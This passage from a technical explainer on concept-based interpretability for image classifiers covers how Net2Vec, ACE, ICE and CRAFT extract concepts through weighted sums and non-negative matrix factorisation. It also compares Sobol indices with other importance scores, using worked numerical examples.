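Fong and Vedaldi then tried adding and subtracting vectors, as people do with word embeddings. In the segmentation task, the nearest concept to grass + blue − green was "sky", a reasonable answer. The cosine similarity was only 0.17 (an angle of about 80 degrees), which is about what one would expect for the closest of several hundred random vectors with 256 entries. It is more interesting that "sky" came first rather than an unrelated concept, but a single well-chosen example can't show that this works in general. Mikriukov and colleagues cite Net2Vec for the claim that networks express concepts as combinations of other concepts, with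 "tree" as roughly "wood" plus "green", but the "sky" result only weakly supports this claim.

Embeddings also make it possible to compare networks. One can calculate the similarity between every pair of concepts within each network, then compare the two tables of similarities. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "boat" in both networks, the tables match in that respect. Comparing the vectors themselves doesn't work, because a "dog" vector from AlexNet's conv5 has 256 entries, while one from another network's layer may have 512. Even when the lengths are equal, channel 66 in one network is unrelated to channel 66 in another.

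The same method works for representations that have nothing to do with images. For this comparison, Fong and Vedaldi used 501 concepts that had segmentation vectors and entries in both WordNet and Word2Vec. WordNet is a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each concept, they made a vector with an entry for each of 1,664 nodes of the hierarchy and marked the nodes on the path to that concept. Word2Vec learns vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and they trained it on text from the English Wikipedia. With 501 concepts, each table of similarities has 125,250 different pairs.

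### Newer networks and the limits of a weighted sum

Schwalbe extended Net2Vec to Mask R-CNN, a large object detector, and stopped thresholding the activations. To find the thresholds, the original method has to load the whole dataset's activations into memory, which is impractical for large networks. Leaving out the thresholds made no difference to the scores on AlexNet and VGG16. The vectors for body parts worked much better in Mask R-CNN than in the two older networks, although Mask R-CNN also received larger images, 400 pixels across instead of 224. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, lists other variants that learn to predict the centre of an object part instead of its outline.

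Mikriukov and colleagues ran Net2Vec on two convolutional classifiers (MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet), two transformer classifiers (ViT and SWIN) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). Single channels again did worst, and using 16 channels did worse than using all of them. The 16-channel result seems to conflict with the peak at 16 channels for objects in AlexNet, but Mikriukov and colleagues appear to have kept the 16 largest weights without retraining them.

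Their comparison also puts single channels at a disadvantage. They counted a position as part of the concept wherever the activation was positive (a sigmoid above one half), whereas Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of activations. A channel that is weakly active over half the image would therefore get a very large mask and a low score. The ranking agrees with what Fong and Vedaldi found, but this choice of threshold probably explains part of the gap.

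Mikriukov and colleagues also clustered the vectors they had fitted to individual pictures of cars. They found distinct groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars in the two detectors, but only the near and middle-distance groups in the four classifiers. Averaging the vectors within each group gave segmentations about as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better. By contrast, Schwalbe found that a single vector for a body part worked about equally well for people at different distances, after allowing for the harsher scoring of small objects. The two findings are compatible. A distant car may have a different best vector partly because it has a different background, and one shared vector can still segment both near and distant cars fairly well.

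Fong and Vedaldi name Net2Vec's reliance on weighted sums as a limitation, and it rules out some quite simple concepts. Suppose that two channels together indicate a dog, but either alone indicates something else. If the segmentation model is to avoid detecting a dog from either channel alone, neither weight can be positive, so their sum can't be positive either. A constant term would solve this problem, but even with one, no weighted sum of two channels could represent a concept that is present only when exactly one of them is active.

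## How CRAFT finds concepts without labels

Unlike Net2Vec, CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) needs no labelled concepts. It explains one class at a time by producing a concept bank, a small set of vectors whose weighted sums approximate the network's activations for images of that class.

Fel and colleagues split the network $f$ into two parts, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The part $g$ turns an image into activations at a chosen layer, and $h$ turns those activations into class scores. If the chosen layer is at the end of the final block, $g$ is the whole encoder and $h$ is the head. CRAFT finds the concepts using only $g$, then uses $h$ to measure how much each concept matters.

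### Choosing images and cutting crops

To explain the class "shovel", Fel and colleagues collect the images that the network classifies as shovels, whether or not they show one. This keeps the network's mistakes, which help explain how it makes decisions. If the network mistakes some photographs of skiers for shovels, for example, those photographs may be the best evidence that ski pants matter to its prediction, but selecting images by their true label would exclude them. Selecting by prediction, however, excludes the shovels that the network failed to recognise, so the bank can't show what went wrong with them.

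CRAFT then cuts crops from each image and enlarges them to the network's input size. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) follows much the same procedure. It uses 100 images per network, resizes each to 224 by 224 pixels, and cuts 16 evenly spaced squares of 64 by 64 pixels from it. This produces 1,600 crops, each enlarged 3.5 times.

ACE used irregular segments instead of crops. Ghorbani and colleagues placed each segment in a frame of the network's input size and filled the rest with a grey value of 117.5, which corresponds to zero for this network. This filling can distort the activations, because the network was trained on photographs, not on segments surrounded by plain grey. Crops need no filling. They also resemble the training data, because many networks are trained on randomly cropped and resized pictures. Fel and colleagues support this point by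 citing RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, which mostly alter pictures in other ways. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* gives a more convincing reason, which is random resized cropping.

A square crop doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so a crop of a saw blade will often include some of the tree trunk. CRAFT can describe such a crop as part blade and part trunk, whereas ACE must assign it to one or the other.

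CRAFT also doesn't need ACE's cleaning step, and every crop influences its result. Ghorbani and colleagues formed 25 clusters per class and kept only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 of the about 7,250 segments from their 50 photographs survive. They then removed whole clusters, such as those whose segments came from only one or a few photographs. Fel and colleagues worry about how much information this cleaning discards.

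### Factorising the activations

Each crop goes through $g$. In a convolutional network, CRAFT then averages each activation map over its positions, which for the final block of ResNet50 leaves 2,048 numbers per crop. Stacking these rows gives a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel. CRAFT approximates $A$ by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{2}\left\|A - UW^{\top}\right\|_F^2$$

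The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, so the formula asks for the $U$ and $W$ whose product is closest to $A$. $W$ is the concept bank. It has $r$ columns, each of which is a concept vector with one weight per channel. $U$ has one row per crop and contains the concept coefficients. Crop $i$ is then approximately a sum of concept vectors:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} U_{ij}\,W_j^{\top}$$

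Fel and colleagues set $r$ to 25 in all their experiments. With 1,600 crops, $A$ has about 3.3 million entries, while $U$ and $W$ together have 91,200, or 36 times fewer. With only 25 vectors, the error can be small only if most of them capture patterns that recur across many crops. CRAFT defines a concept only as one of these vectors, and nothing in the formula requires a vector to mean anything to a person.

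Finding the best $U$ and $W$ together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in reasonable time for large matrices. But if $W$ is fixed, finding the best $U$ is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor solution. The same is true of finding $W$ with $U$ fixed. Solvers therefore alternate between the two matrices until the error stops falling. The result is usually good, but it may not be the best or the only one.

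Fel and colleagues start with a solution from scikit-learn, a standard software library, and refine it with their own solver, which uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM keeps two copies of each matrix, one that can take any values to fit the data and one whose negative entries are set to zero, and gradually forces them to agree.

NMF minimises the error in the approximated activations and counts every channel equally. An error in a channel with a large weight for "shovel" counts the same as one in a channel with a weight of zero, so a small error in $A$ can change the network's prediction. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's approximation. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct. Their method, *FACE*, adds a penalty for changed predictions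 to the error that NMF minimises.

### What the ban on negative numbers achieves

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that NMF, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA) all approximate $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices, but under different restrictions. K-means, which ACE uses, allows only one nonzero coefficient per crop, which must be 1. PCA allows negative numbers but requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other.

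In NMF, a concept can only add to the activations. If the vector for "blade" has a large weight on channel 12, any crop that contains "blade" gets a high reconstructed value on channel 12, and no other concept can cancel it. We can therefore interpret each concept separately, as a part of the crop.

PCA's vectors are harder to interpret. Suppose the images classified as "chain saw" show either people sawing in a forest or saws on a workshop shelf. PCA might return one vector that is positive on channels for leaves and negative on channels for shelves. The crops with the highest coefficients would all show leaves, so a person who looked only at those crops would not learn that the vector also represents the absence of shelves. PCA also measures how crops differ from the average, so it can miss a pattern that all the crops share. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a dog's head in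 the class "dog".

K-means can't represent an activation as a mixture of concepts, and it is sensitive to the strength of activations as well as their direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that two clusters can lie in nearly the same direction from zero, one with weak activations and one with strong ones. K-means would count these as two concepts, whereas NMF can represent both using one vector with different coefficients.

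Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on the last layer of several networks, using 10 ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| | k-means | NMF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Change in concepts between data subsets (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
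| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its reconstructions are closer to activations that the network produces. PCA can produce negative values, which are impossible after a ReLU. But none of the methods is very accurate. If the relative error is the usual ratio of norms, NMF leaves about a third of the squared activations unexplained.

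The coefficients are also less sparse than one might expect, since Fel and colleagues chose NMF partly because it encourages zeros and so should describe each crop with a few concepts. K-means uses exactly one concept for each crop, so its sparsity of 0.95 (the share of coefficients that are zero) implies about 20 concepts per class. NMF's sparsity in ResNet50 is 0.44, which means the average crop uses about 11 of the 20. The coefficients were sparser in the other two networks, where about two thirds were zero.

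People also find NMF's concepts easier to recognise than PCA's. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA. Guessing would give 20%. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three of their experiments, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant in only one. In both ImageNet experiments, participants shown PCA's concepts were wrong much more often than those shown the other methods' concepts, but about as confident. This is strong evidence for preferring NMF to PCA, while the case against k-means rests more on its poor reconstructions.

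### Decomposing a new image

Once CRAFT has computed a concept bank, it can describe any image in terms of that bank. It keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients $u$ that best reproduce the image's activations:

$$\min_{u \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\left\|g(x) - uW^{\top}\right\|^2$$

This problem is called non-negative least squares (NNLS). Here is an invented example with three channels and two concepts:

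$$W_{\text{blade}} = (4, 0, 2), \qquad W_{\text{jeans}} = (0, 3, 1)$$

If a photograph has the activations (8, 3, 5), the solution is exact: 2 × (4, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (8, 3, 5), with coefficients of 2 for "blade" and 1 for "jeans". A coefficient is only comparable with other coefficients for the same concept, because doubling a concept's vector and halving its coefficients leaves the product unchanged. The coefficients here therefore do not mean that the photograph contains twice as much blade as jeans.

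For a photograph with the activations (8, 0, 1), the best coefficients without the non-negativity restriction would be 1.72 for "blade" and −0.24 for "jeans". The reconstruction would be about (6.9, −0.7, 3.2). The network could never produce the negative activation, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of jeans would mean. NNLS sets "jeans" to 0 and "blade" to 1.7, which gives (6.8, 0, 3.4). The sum of squared errors rises only from 6.6 to 7.2.

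The example also shows that NNLS returns an answer even when the fit is poor. The third channel should be 1, but the reconstruction gives 3.4, and the coefficients alone don't show this error. The astronaut labelled "shovel" may be a similar case. If the bank comes from ordinary photographs of shovels and snow, it has no vector for spacesuits, and NNLS can only approximate the suit's activations with the closest concepts available. A high coefficient for "ski pants" shows that the suit's activations resemble those of ski pants more than those of other concepts in the bank. The size of the remaining error is worth checking before concluding that the network can't tell the two apart.

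Because CRAFT averages over all positions, a concept's coefficient also depends on how much of the picture it covers. A blade that fills one of the 64-by-64-pixel crops that produced the bank covers only a twelfth of the full photograph, so its coefficient there will tend to be much lower.

### The concepts for "chain saw"

Fel and colleagues illustrate the output with the class "chain saw" in ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50. They show six concepts, each with the crops that have the highest coefficients for it. From these crops, they describe the concepts as the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

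Of the six concepts, only the engine and the blade are parts of a chain saw. The other four come from the typical photograph of one, in which a person in jeans cuts wood outdoors. The jerseys that ACE found for "basketball" also came from the surroundings.

NMF finds whatever patterns are common and strong in the activations, so jeans could be in the bank even if the head ignored them. The crops at least reflect something the network learned. When Fel and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, the main concepts for "chain saw" were groups of crops with similar colours.

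Other classes produced similar mixtures. The concepts shown for "church" were a vault, a cross and stained glass, and those for "English springer", a dog breed, were eyes, nose and fluffy ears. One of the three concepts shown for "garbage truck" was a two-wheeler.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts remain unclear even after a person has looked at the crops. Fel and colleagues attribute this partly to the late layers, where the network blends the different patterns that belong to a class. CRAFT is called "recursive" because it addresses this by factorising again at an earlier layer, where the patterns may still be separate.

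For an unclear concept $j$, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients in column $j$ of $U$. It runs these crops through $g'$, a shortened encoder that stops at an earlier layer, and applies NMF to the resulting activations. The new concept vectors are sub-concepts of $j$. In ResNet50, vectors from the last block have 2,048 entries and those from the block before it have 1,024, so one can't compare the sub-concept vectors directly with the original, and only the crops link a concept to its sub-concepts.

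CRAFT usually starts at the final block but can also be applied to earlier ones. Fel and colleagues regard even the first factorisation as a recursive step. The images the network classifies as "parachute" already form a group at its output, and factorising their activations one layer earlier splits that group into concepts.

The 10% cut-off is the same for every concept, however common it is. If vegetation appears in 40% of the crops for "chain saw", recursion uses only the quarter of them where it is strongest, and may miss a kind of vegetation that produces weaker activations. If a concept appears in only 2% of the crops, most of the selected crops don't contain it. Each round also keeps only a tenth of the crops, so 1,600 crops become 160 after one round and 16 after two, which is too few to extract 25 concepts. Going back several layers therefore requires starting with far more crops.

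CRAFT's recursion still requires a person to decide which concepts are unclear, how far back to go and when to stop. Fel and colleagues therefore seem to overstate it a little when they present it as a way to find the right layer automatically, whereas ACE and ICE make the user choose one in advance.

### Does ICE treat grass in two places as two concepts?

Like ICE, CRAFT applies NMF to activations. The ICE paper contradicts Fel and colleagues' claim that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as distinct concepts.

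In ICE, Zhang and colleagues gave every position in a picture its own row, because a convolutional network processes every position with the same weights. Their concept vectors therefore have no entry that could record a location. The claim would be true only if ICE put each picture in a single row with 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 columns, which would give a concept vector separate weights for the top and the bottom of the picture.

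Grass in two places can still produce somewhat different activations, for instance because the grass at the top is next to trees and the grass at the bottom is next to somebody's shoes. This difference would come from the encoder, and crops from the two places could differ for similar reasons.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues later describe the difference more carefully. ICE factorises the activation maps before pooling, which they call "localized", and CRAFT factorises after pooling, which makes its concepts "location invariant". The term "localized" is fair if it means only that ICE gives a coefficient for every position. But ICE can also score a whole picture by averaging these coefficients, as Zhang and colleagues do to select example images. Bhusal and colleagues nevertheless repeat the criticism that ICE discovers only localised concepts.

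The more important difference is between positions and crops. An activation in the last block depends on a wide area of the picture, so the activation at a position that shows grass may also reflect the cow standing next to it. A crop's activations can't depend on anything outside the crop, so when a crop of plain grass has a high coefficient, the grass must be responsible. However, CRAFT enlarges the crop to several times its original size before passing it to the network, which may change how the network responds.

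### What CRAFT needs

CRAFT needs enough images for each class. Fel and colleagues warn that the concept bank may be poor where data are scarce. Selecting images by the network's predicted class can worsen the shortage, because the network may rarely predict a class even if the dataset contains many examples of it.

The user also has to choose $r$. If it is too small, one vector may cover several unrelated patterns, and if it is too large, one pattern may be split among several vectors. ACE, for example, returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network really represents them differently. The same doubt applies to CRAFT, because the reconstruction error keeps falling as $r$ grows and so can't be used to find the right number of vectors.

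CRAFT builds a separate concept bank for each class, so grass may have one vector for "golf ball" and a slightly different one for "chain saw", and the method does not link the two. With 25 concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would produce 25,000 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space. Fel, Boutin and colleagues regard such large collections as a promising way to study superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has channels.

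NMF needs activations that are zero or positive. The final block of ResNet50 meets this requirement because of its ReLU, but transformers generally do not. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) attributes their negative activations to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small negative values through. GELU is only part of the reason, because a standard transformer block also adds the output of a linear layer to its own input, and the sum can be strongly negative whatever function comes before the linear layer.

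Setting the negative values to zero or shifting everything upwards may distort the activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers have instead relaxed the factorisation. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in $W$ but not in $U$, for vision transformers. A picture still can't contain a negative amount of a concept, but two concepts can now cancel each other. If one concept vector has a weight of 3 on a channel and another has −3, a picture that contains both in equal amounts has a reconstructed value of zero there. This makes it less safe to interpret a concept separately from the others than in ResNet50.

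*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies Semi-NMF to models that process images and text. It penalizes the sum of the coefficients because only a few concepts should be present in each input. The penalty also applies when the method decomposes a new input, so small coefficients tend to become exactly zero. The study of video transformers uses another variant, Convex NMF, which allows negative values in the data and builds one of the two matrices from weighted averages of the data's columns.

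The main alternatives to these methods are sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Semi-NMF has found features of competitive quality in small tests, but systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

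## How CRAFT measures which concepts matter to a prediction

Because NMF doesn't use the head, the concept bank can include concepts that don't affect the prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. CRAFT therefore scores each concept in a second step, by measuring how much the class's output changes when the amount of that concept changes.

CRAFT scores each concept by its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs affect its output. Fel had already used Sobol indices to make heatmaps, but by masking regions of the image rather than concepts.

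### Masking concepts at random

Take the concept coefficients $u$ of one crop. CRAFT draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiplies the concept's coefficient by it. A value of 0 removes the concept, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. CRAFT then rebuilds the activations from the masked coefficients and runs the head on them:

$$Y = h\big((u \odot M)\,W^{\top}\big), \qquad M_1, \dots, M_r \sim \mathcal{U}([0,1]) \text{ independently}$$

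The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Repeating this with many masks produces many different outputs, and the Sobol index measures how much of their variance is due to each concept:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big(\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big)}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ is all the masks except the one for concept $i$. The numerator is the variance of the output when only $M_i$ changes, averaged over all settings of the other masks. The denominator is the output's total variance. The index is 0 if concept $i$ has no effect on the output and 1 if no other concept has an effect.

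The index is called "total" because it includes interactions between concepts. Suppose the output is high only when "blade" and "engine" are both present, so that $Y = M_1 M_2$. Each concept alone explains 3/7 of the variance, and their interaction explains the remaining 1/7. The total index counts this 1/7 for both concepts, so each gets 4/7, or 0.57, and the two indices add up to more than 1.

The Hoeffding decomposition splits the output into a separate term for every subset of the concepts. A concept's total index is the share of variance from all the subsets that contain it. With 25 concepts there are over 33 million subsets, but the formula above doesn't require computing their terms one by one.

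Fel and colleagues estimate the index with a method called the Jansen estimator. It starts from two independent sets of $N$ masks. For each concept $i$, it copies the first set but takes the values of $M_i$ from the second. The head's outputs $Y_n$ and $Y_n^{(i)}$ for the two versions of mask $n$ can then differ only because of concept $i$:

$$S_i^T \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(Y_n - Y_n^{(i)}\big)^2}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

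The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than ordinary random numbers, so fewer masks are needed. In their later comparison of importance scores, Fel, Boutin and colleagues set $N$ to 32. With 25 concepts, the head runs 32 × 26 = 832 times per crop, but the encoder runs only once because the masking happens after it.

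A score for a whole class combines many crops, and a simple average can understate the importance of a rare concept. Suppose "jeans" has an index of 0.9 in 2% of the crops and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.018, lower than that of a concept with an index of 0.05 in every crop. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) raises this problem for concepts in language models and uses a distinction from causal inference between a concept's average effect over all inputs and its average effect over the inputs that contain it. The second average is more informative for a rare concept.

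### The exact answer for the final block

For the final block of a ResNet, the sampling is unnecessary if the output is the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability. After pooling, the head is a single linear layer, so the logit of the masked activations is

$$Y = b + \sum_{j=1}^{r} M_j\, u_j\, c_j$$

where $b$ is a constant and $c_j$ is the effect of one unit of concept $j$ on the logit. ICE's importance score is the same number, the product of the concept vector and the class's weights.

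A random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. If only $M_i$ varies, the variance of $Y$ is therefore $(u_i c_i)^2/12$, whatever the other masks are. Because the masks are independent, the overall variance is the sum of such terms. The factor of 1/12 cancels, which leaves

$$S_i^T = \frac{(u_i c_i)^2}{\sum_j (u_j c_j)^2}$$

A linear head has no interactions, so these indices always add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three concepts:

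| Concept | $u_i$ | $c_i$ | Contribution $u_i c_i$ | Squared | $S_i^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

Concept 1 contributes 6 of the 9 points that the concepts add to the logit, or 67%, but its index is 0.88 because squaring exaggerates the lead of the largest contribution. A reader who reads the index as a share of the logit will underestimate the other concepts.

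Squaring also makes the ranking depend on how finely NMF divides the activations. Suppose a larger $r$ splits concept 1 into three similar vectors that contribute 2 each. The squares are then 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, so each of the three vectors has an index of 0.24, the same as concept 2. Concept 1 no longer ranks above concept 2, even though the network hasn't changed and the three contributions still add up to 6.

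### The missing sign

Squaring also removes the sign. If $c_1$ were −3 instead of 3, concept 1 would lower the logit by 6 points, and its index would still be 0.88. A concept that lowers the logit can rank first even when the network confidently predicts the class. For example, if four concepts contribute 2 each and a fifth contributes −3, the logit is 5 (ignoring the constant), but the fifth concept has an index of 0.36 and the others have 0.16 each.

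For the astronaut that ResNet50 labelled "shovel", high Sobol indices for "dirt" and "ski pants" would not show whether these concepts raised or lowered the "shovel" score, though it's plausible that they raised it. In the final block, one can show the direction by reporting $u_i c_i$ instead of the index or next to it. NMF's coefficients $u_i$ can't be negative, so the sign of a contribution is the sign of $c_i$.

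Even a positive contribution doesn't always favour the class over other classes. If "snow" raises the logits for "shovel" and "snowplow" by 3 points each, it contributes positively to both classes but doesn't affect which of the two scores higher. To explain why the network predicted "shovel" rather than "snowplow", one would use the difference between the two logits as the output. The head is still linear, so the same formula applies with the difference between the two values of $c_i$.

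### How the index differs from TCAV's score

The Sobol index measures the size of a concept's effect on the prediction but not its direction. TCAV's score gives only the direction, because it counts only the sign of the gradient.

Fel and colleagues object to TCAV because neural network gradients are noisy, and get noisier the further a layer is from the output. A gradient also describes only tiny changes around the current activations, while CRAFT's masks can remove a concept entirely. The objection is reasonable for early layers but does not apply in the final block, where the gradient with respect to a coefficient is exactly $c_i$ for every image.

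The gradient has a different problem there, because it ignores how much of the concept is present. A concept with $c_i = 5$ and a coefficient of 1 adds five points to the logit, while one with $c_i = 1$ and a coefficient of 4 adds four points. The gradient ranks the second concept higher, and the Sobol index ranks the first higher.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Fel and colleagues compared the two scores using deletion and insertion tests, both adapted from research on heatmaps. The deletion test removes concepts one at a time, most important first. It sets each concept's coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activations and records the new logit. If the ranking is good, the logit falls quickly. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds the most important ones first, so a good ranking makes the logit rise quickly.

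The experiment used a trained ResNet50V2 and 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves than the TCAV ranking in both tests, including when PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) or another factorisation, RCA, replaced NMF.

However, TCAV may have been a weak baseline. In the final block, its score can only be 0 or 1, so every concept that raises the logit scores 1. If Fel and colleagues ran the test there, they compared the Sobol index with a score that could barely rank the concepts. The test also removes concepts the same way the Sobol index does, by shrinking coefficients towards zero and running the head on the result, which favours the index over a gradient-based score.

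With a linear head, one can also work out the best possible ranking. Suppose four concepts contribute 4, −3, 2 and 1 to the logit, and the constant is zero. Their Sobol indices are 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Removing them in that order gives a different curve from removing them in order of signed contribution:

| Concepts removed | Logit, Sobol order | Logit, signed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
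| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second concept that the Sobol order removes is the one with −3, so the logit goes back up. The signed order removes that concept last. The Sobol ranking can therefore beat TCAV and still be worse than the signed ranking, which takes one multiplication per concept.

### Importance as attribution in concept space

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that scoring concepts is the same kind of problem as making a heatmap. A heatmap method measures how the output depends on each pixel, and a concept importance score measures how it depends on each coefficient. Any heatmap method can therefore score concepts if the coefficients $u$ are treated as the input to a model that rebuilds the activations and then runs the head. TCAV's gradient and CRAFT's Sobol index are two special cases, and the paper adds seven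 more.

Occlusion removes one concept and measures how much the output drops. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient as all the coefficients increase from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the concept's coefficient. RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the concept untouched. SmoothGrad adds noise to the coefficients and averages the resulting gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

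With a linear head, most of these methods reduce to simple formulas:

| Method | Score of concept $i$ with a linear head |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $c_i$ |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | $u_i c_i$ |
| RISE | $\tfrac{1}{2}u_i c_i$ plus a constant shared by all concepts |
| VarGrad | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | $(u_i c_i)^2 / \sum_j (u_j c_j)^2$ |

The last row is the result derived above. According to the paper, all seven methods have such a formula, but its appendix doesn't give one for the Sobol index or for HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. The appendix also gives half the correct value for Integrated Gradients. The gradient of a linear head is constant, so averaging it along a path leaves it unchanged. The error doesn't affect the ranking.

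The paper's first theorem is that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE are optimal in the deletion and insertion tests when the concepts come from the last layer before the logits. The proof uses matroid theory, but the result can also be understood from the fact that the logit is a constant plus the sum of the concepts' contributions $u_i c_i$. All four methods rank concepts by these contributions, and removing the largest first always leaves the smallest possible sum.

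Under the theorem's more general condition, a method is optimal if a concept with an equal or larger contribution always gets an equal or larger score. This condition is slightly too broad, because VarGrad meets it by giving every concept a score of zero, and a ranking in which all concepts tie is useless. The condition should require a strictly larger contribution to get a strictly larger score.

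The second theorem concerns C-μFidelity, a test that removes random sets of concepts and measures the correlation between the drop in the output and the summed importance of the removed concepts. The same four methods reach a correlation of 1, because the drop equals the sum of the removed contributions.

Neither theorem covers the Sobol index. It ranks concepts in the best order if all contributions are positive, since squaring then preserves the order, but not in general. For C-μFidelity, the correlation between Sobol indices and drops would be 0.99 with the contributions of 6, 2 and 1 in the first example, but only 0.28 with contributions of 4, −3, 2 and 1. Nearly all the loss of correlation occurs because squaring removes the sign, so how well the index works in the final block depends on how often concepts lower the predicted class's score.

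For the rest of the paper, Fel, Boutin and colleagues, several of whom developed CRAFT, combine NMF in the last layer with Integrated Gradients instead of the Sobol index. The theorems don't apply to earlier layers, where the head isn't linear. In a ResNet50, scores on all three tests were generally worse for layers further from the output.

CRAFT also uses the scores of individual images to describe a class. It calls a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one in an image, and reliable if the network usually classifies those images correctly. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of the images. A concept described as a pile of round, yellow objects was unreliable, with an accuracy of only 40%. Scores for single images can also help explain mistakes. The network labelled both an orange and a cathedral roof "lemon", the orange because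 of its peel and the roof because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

### Importance scores since 2025

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) extends additive contributions to earlier layers by changing the network. Its classifiers use B-cos layers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs with weights that depend on the image. Multiplying these weights through the layers gives the exact contribution of each concept to the logit for that image. A sparse autoencoder supplies the concepts, and the later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from them. The contributions therefore add up to the logit at any layer, as the terms $u_i c_i$ do (apart from the constant) in the final block of a ResNet.

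In deletion tests on these networks, deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and accuracy much faster than deleting them in order of gradient or Sobol index. The gap was largest at earlier layers. At the second of four blocks, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Those concepts contribute to every decision, but ranking by contribution still worked best when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues protected them from deletion. This is good evidence against the Sobol index as a general measure of importance. However, the exact contributions are available only in B-cos networks, so the method can't explain an existing ResNet50, and adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by up to 3%.

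Many researchers still use scores without a sign. Bhusal and colleagues kept the total Sobol index for FACE, citing the evidence that it identifies important concepts better than TCAV. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) adds up the absolute values of the gradient of the predicted class's probability and shows the three concepts with the highest totals. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) applies a linear classifier to concepts that are either present or absent, and defines a concept's importance as the absolute value of its weight, which discards the sign the weight already had. A concept with a large negative weight therefore gets a high score, although its presence makes the class less likely.

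Other recent work addresses concepts that get credit only because they accompany others. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each labelled concept explains, given all the other concepts and the correct answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without an artificial microscope-lens border, so the network can't have learned to rely on the border. They then analysed it with pictures in which the border often accompanied melanoma. A linear probe, which tests whether one can predict a concept from the activations, still gave the border up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

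Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on simulated images, where they could calculate the true importance of 100 concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the logit, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the logit, an ordinary regression measure was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. The seven methods included concept activation vectors but not Sobol indices, so the experiment doesn't show how CRAFT would have performed.

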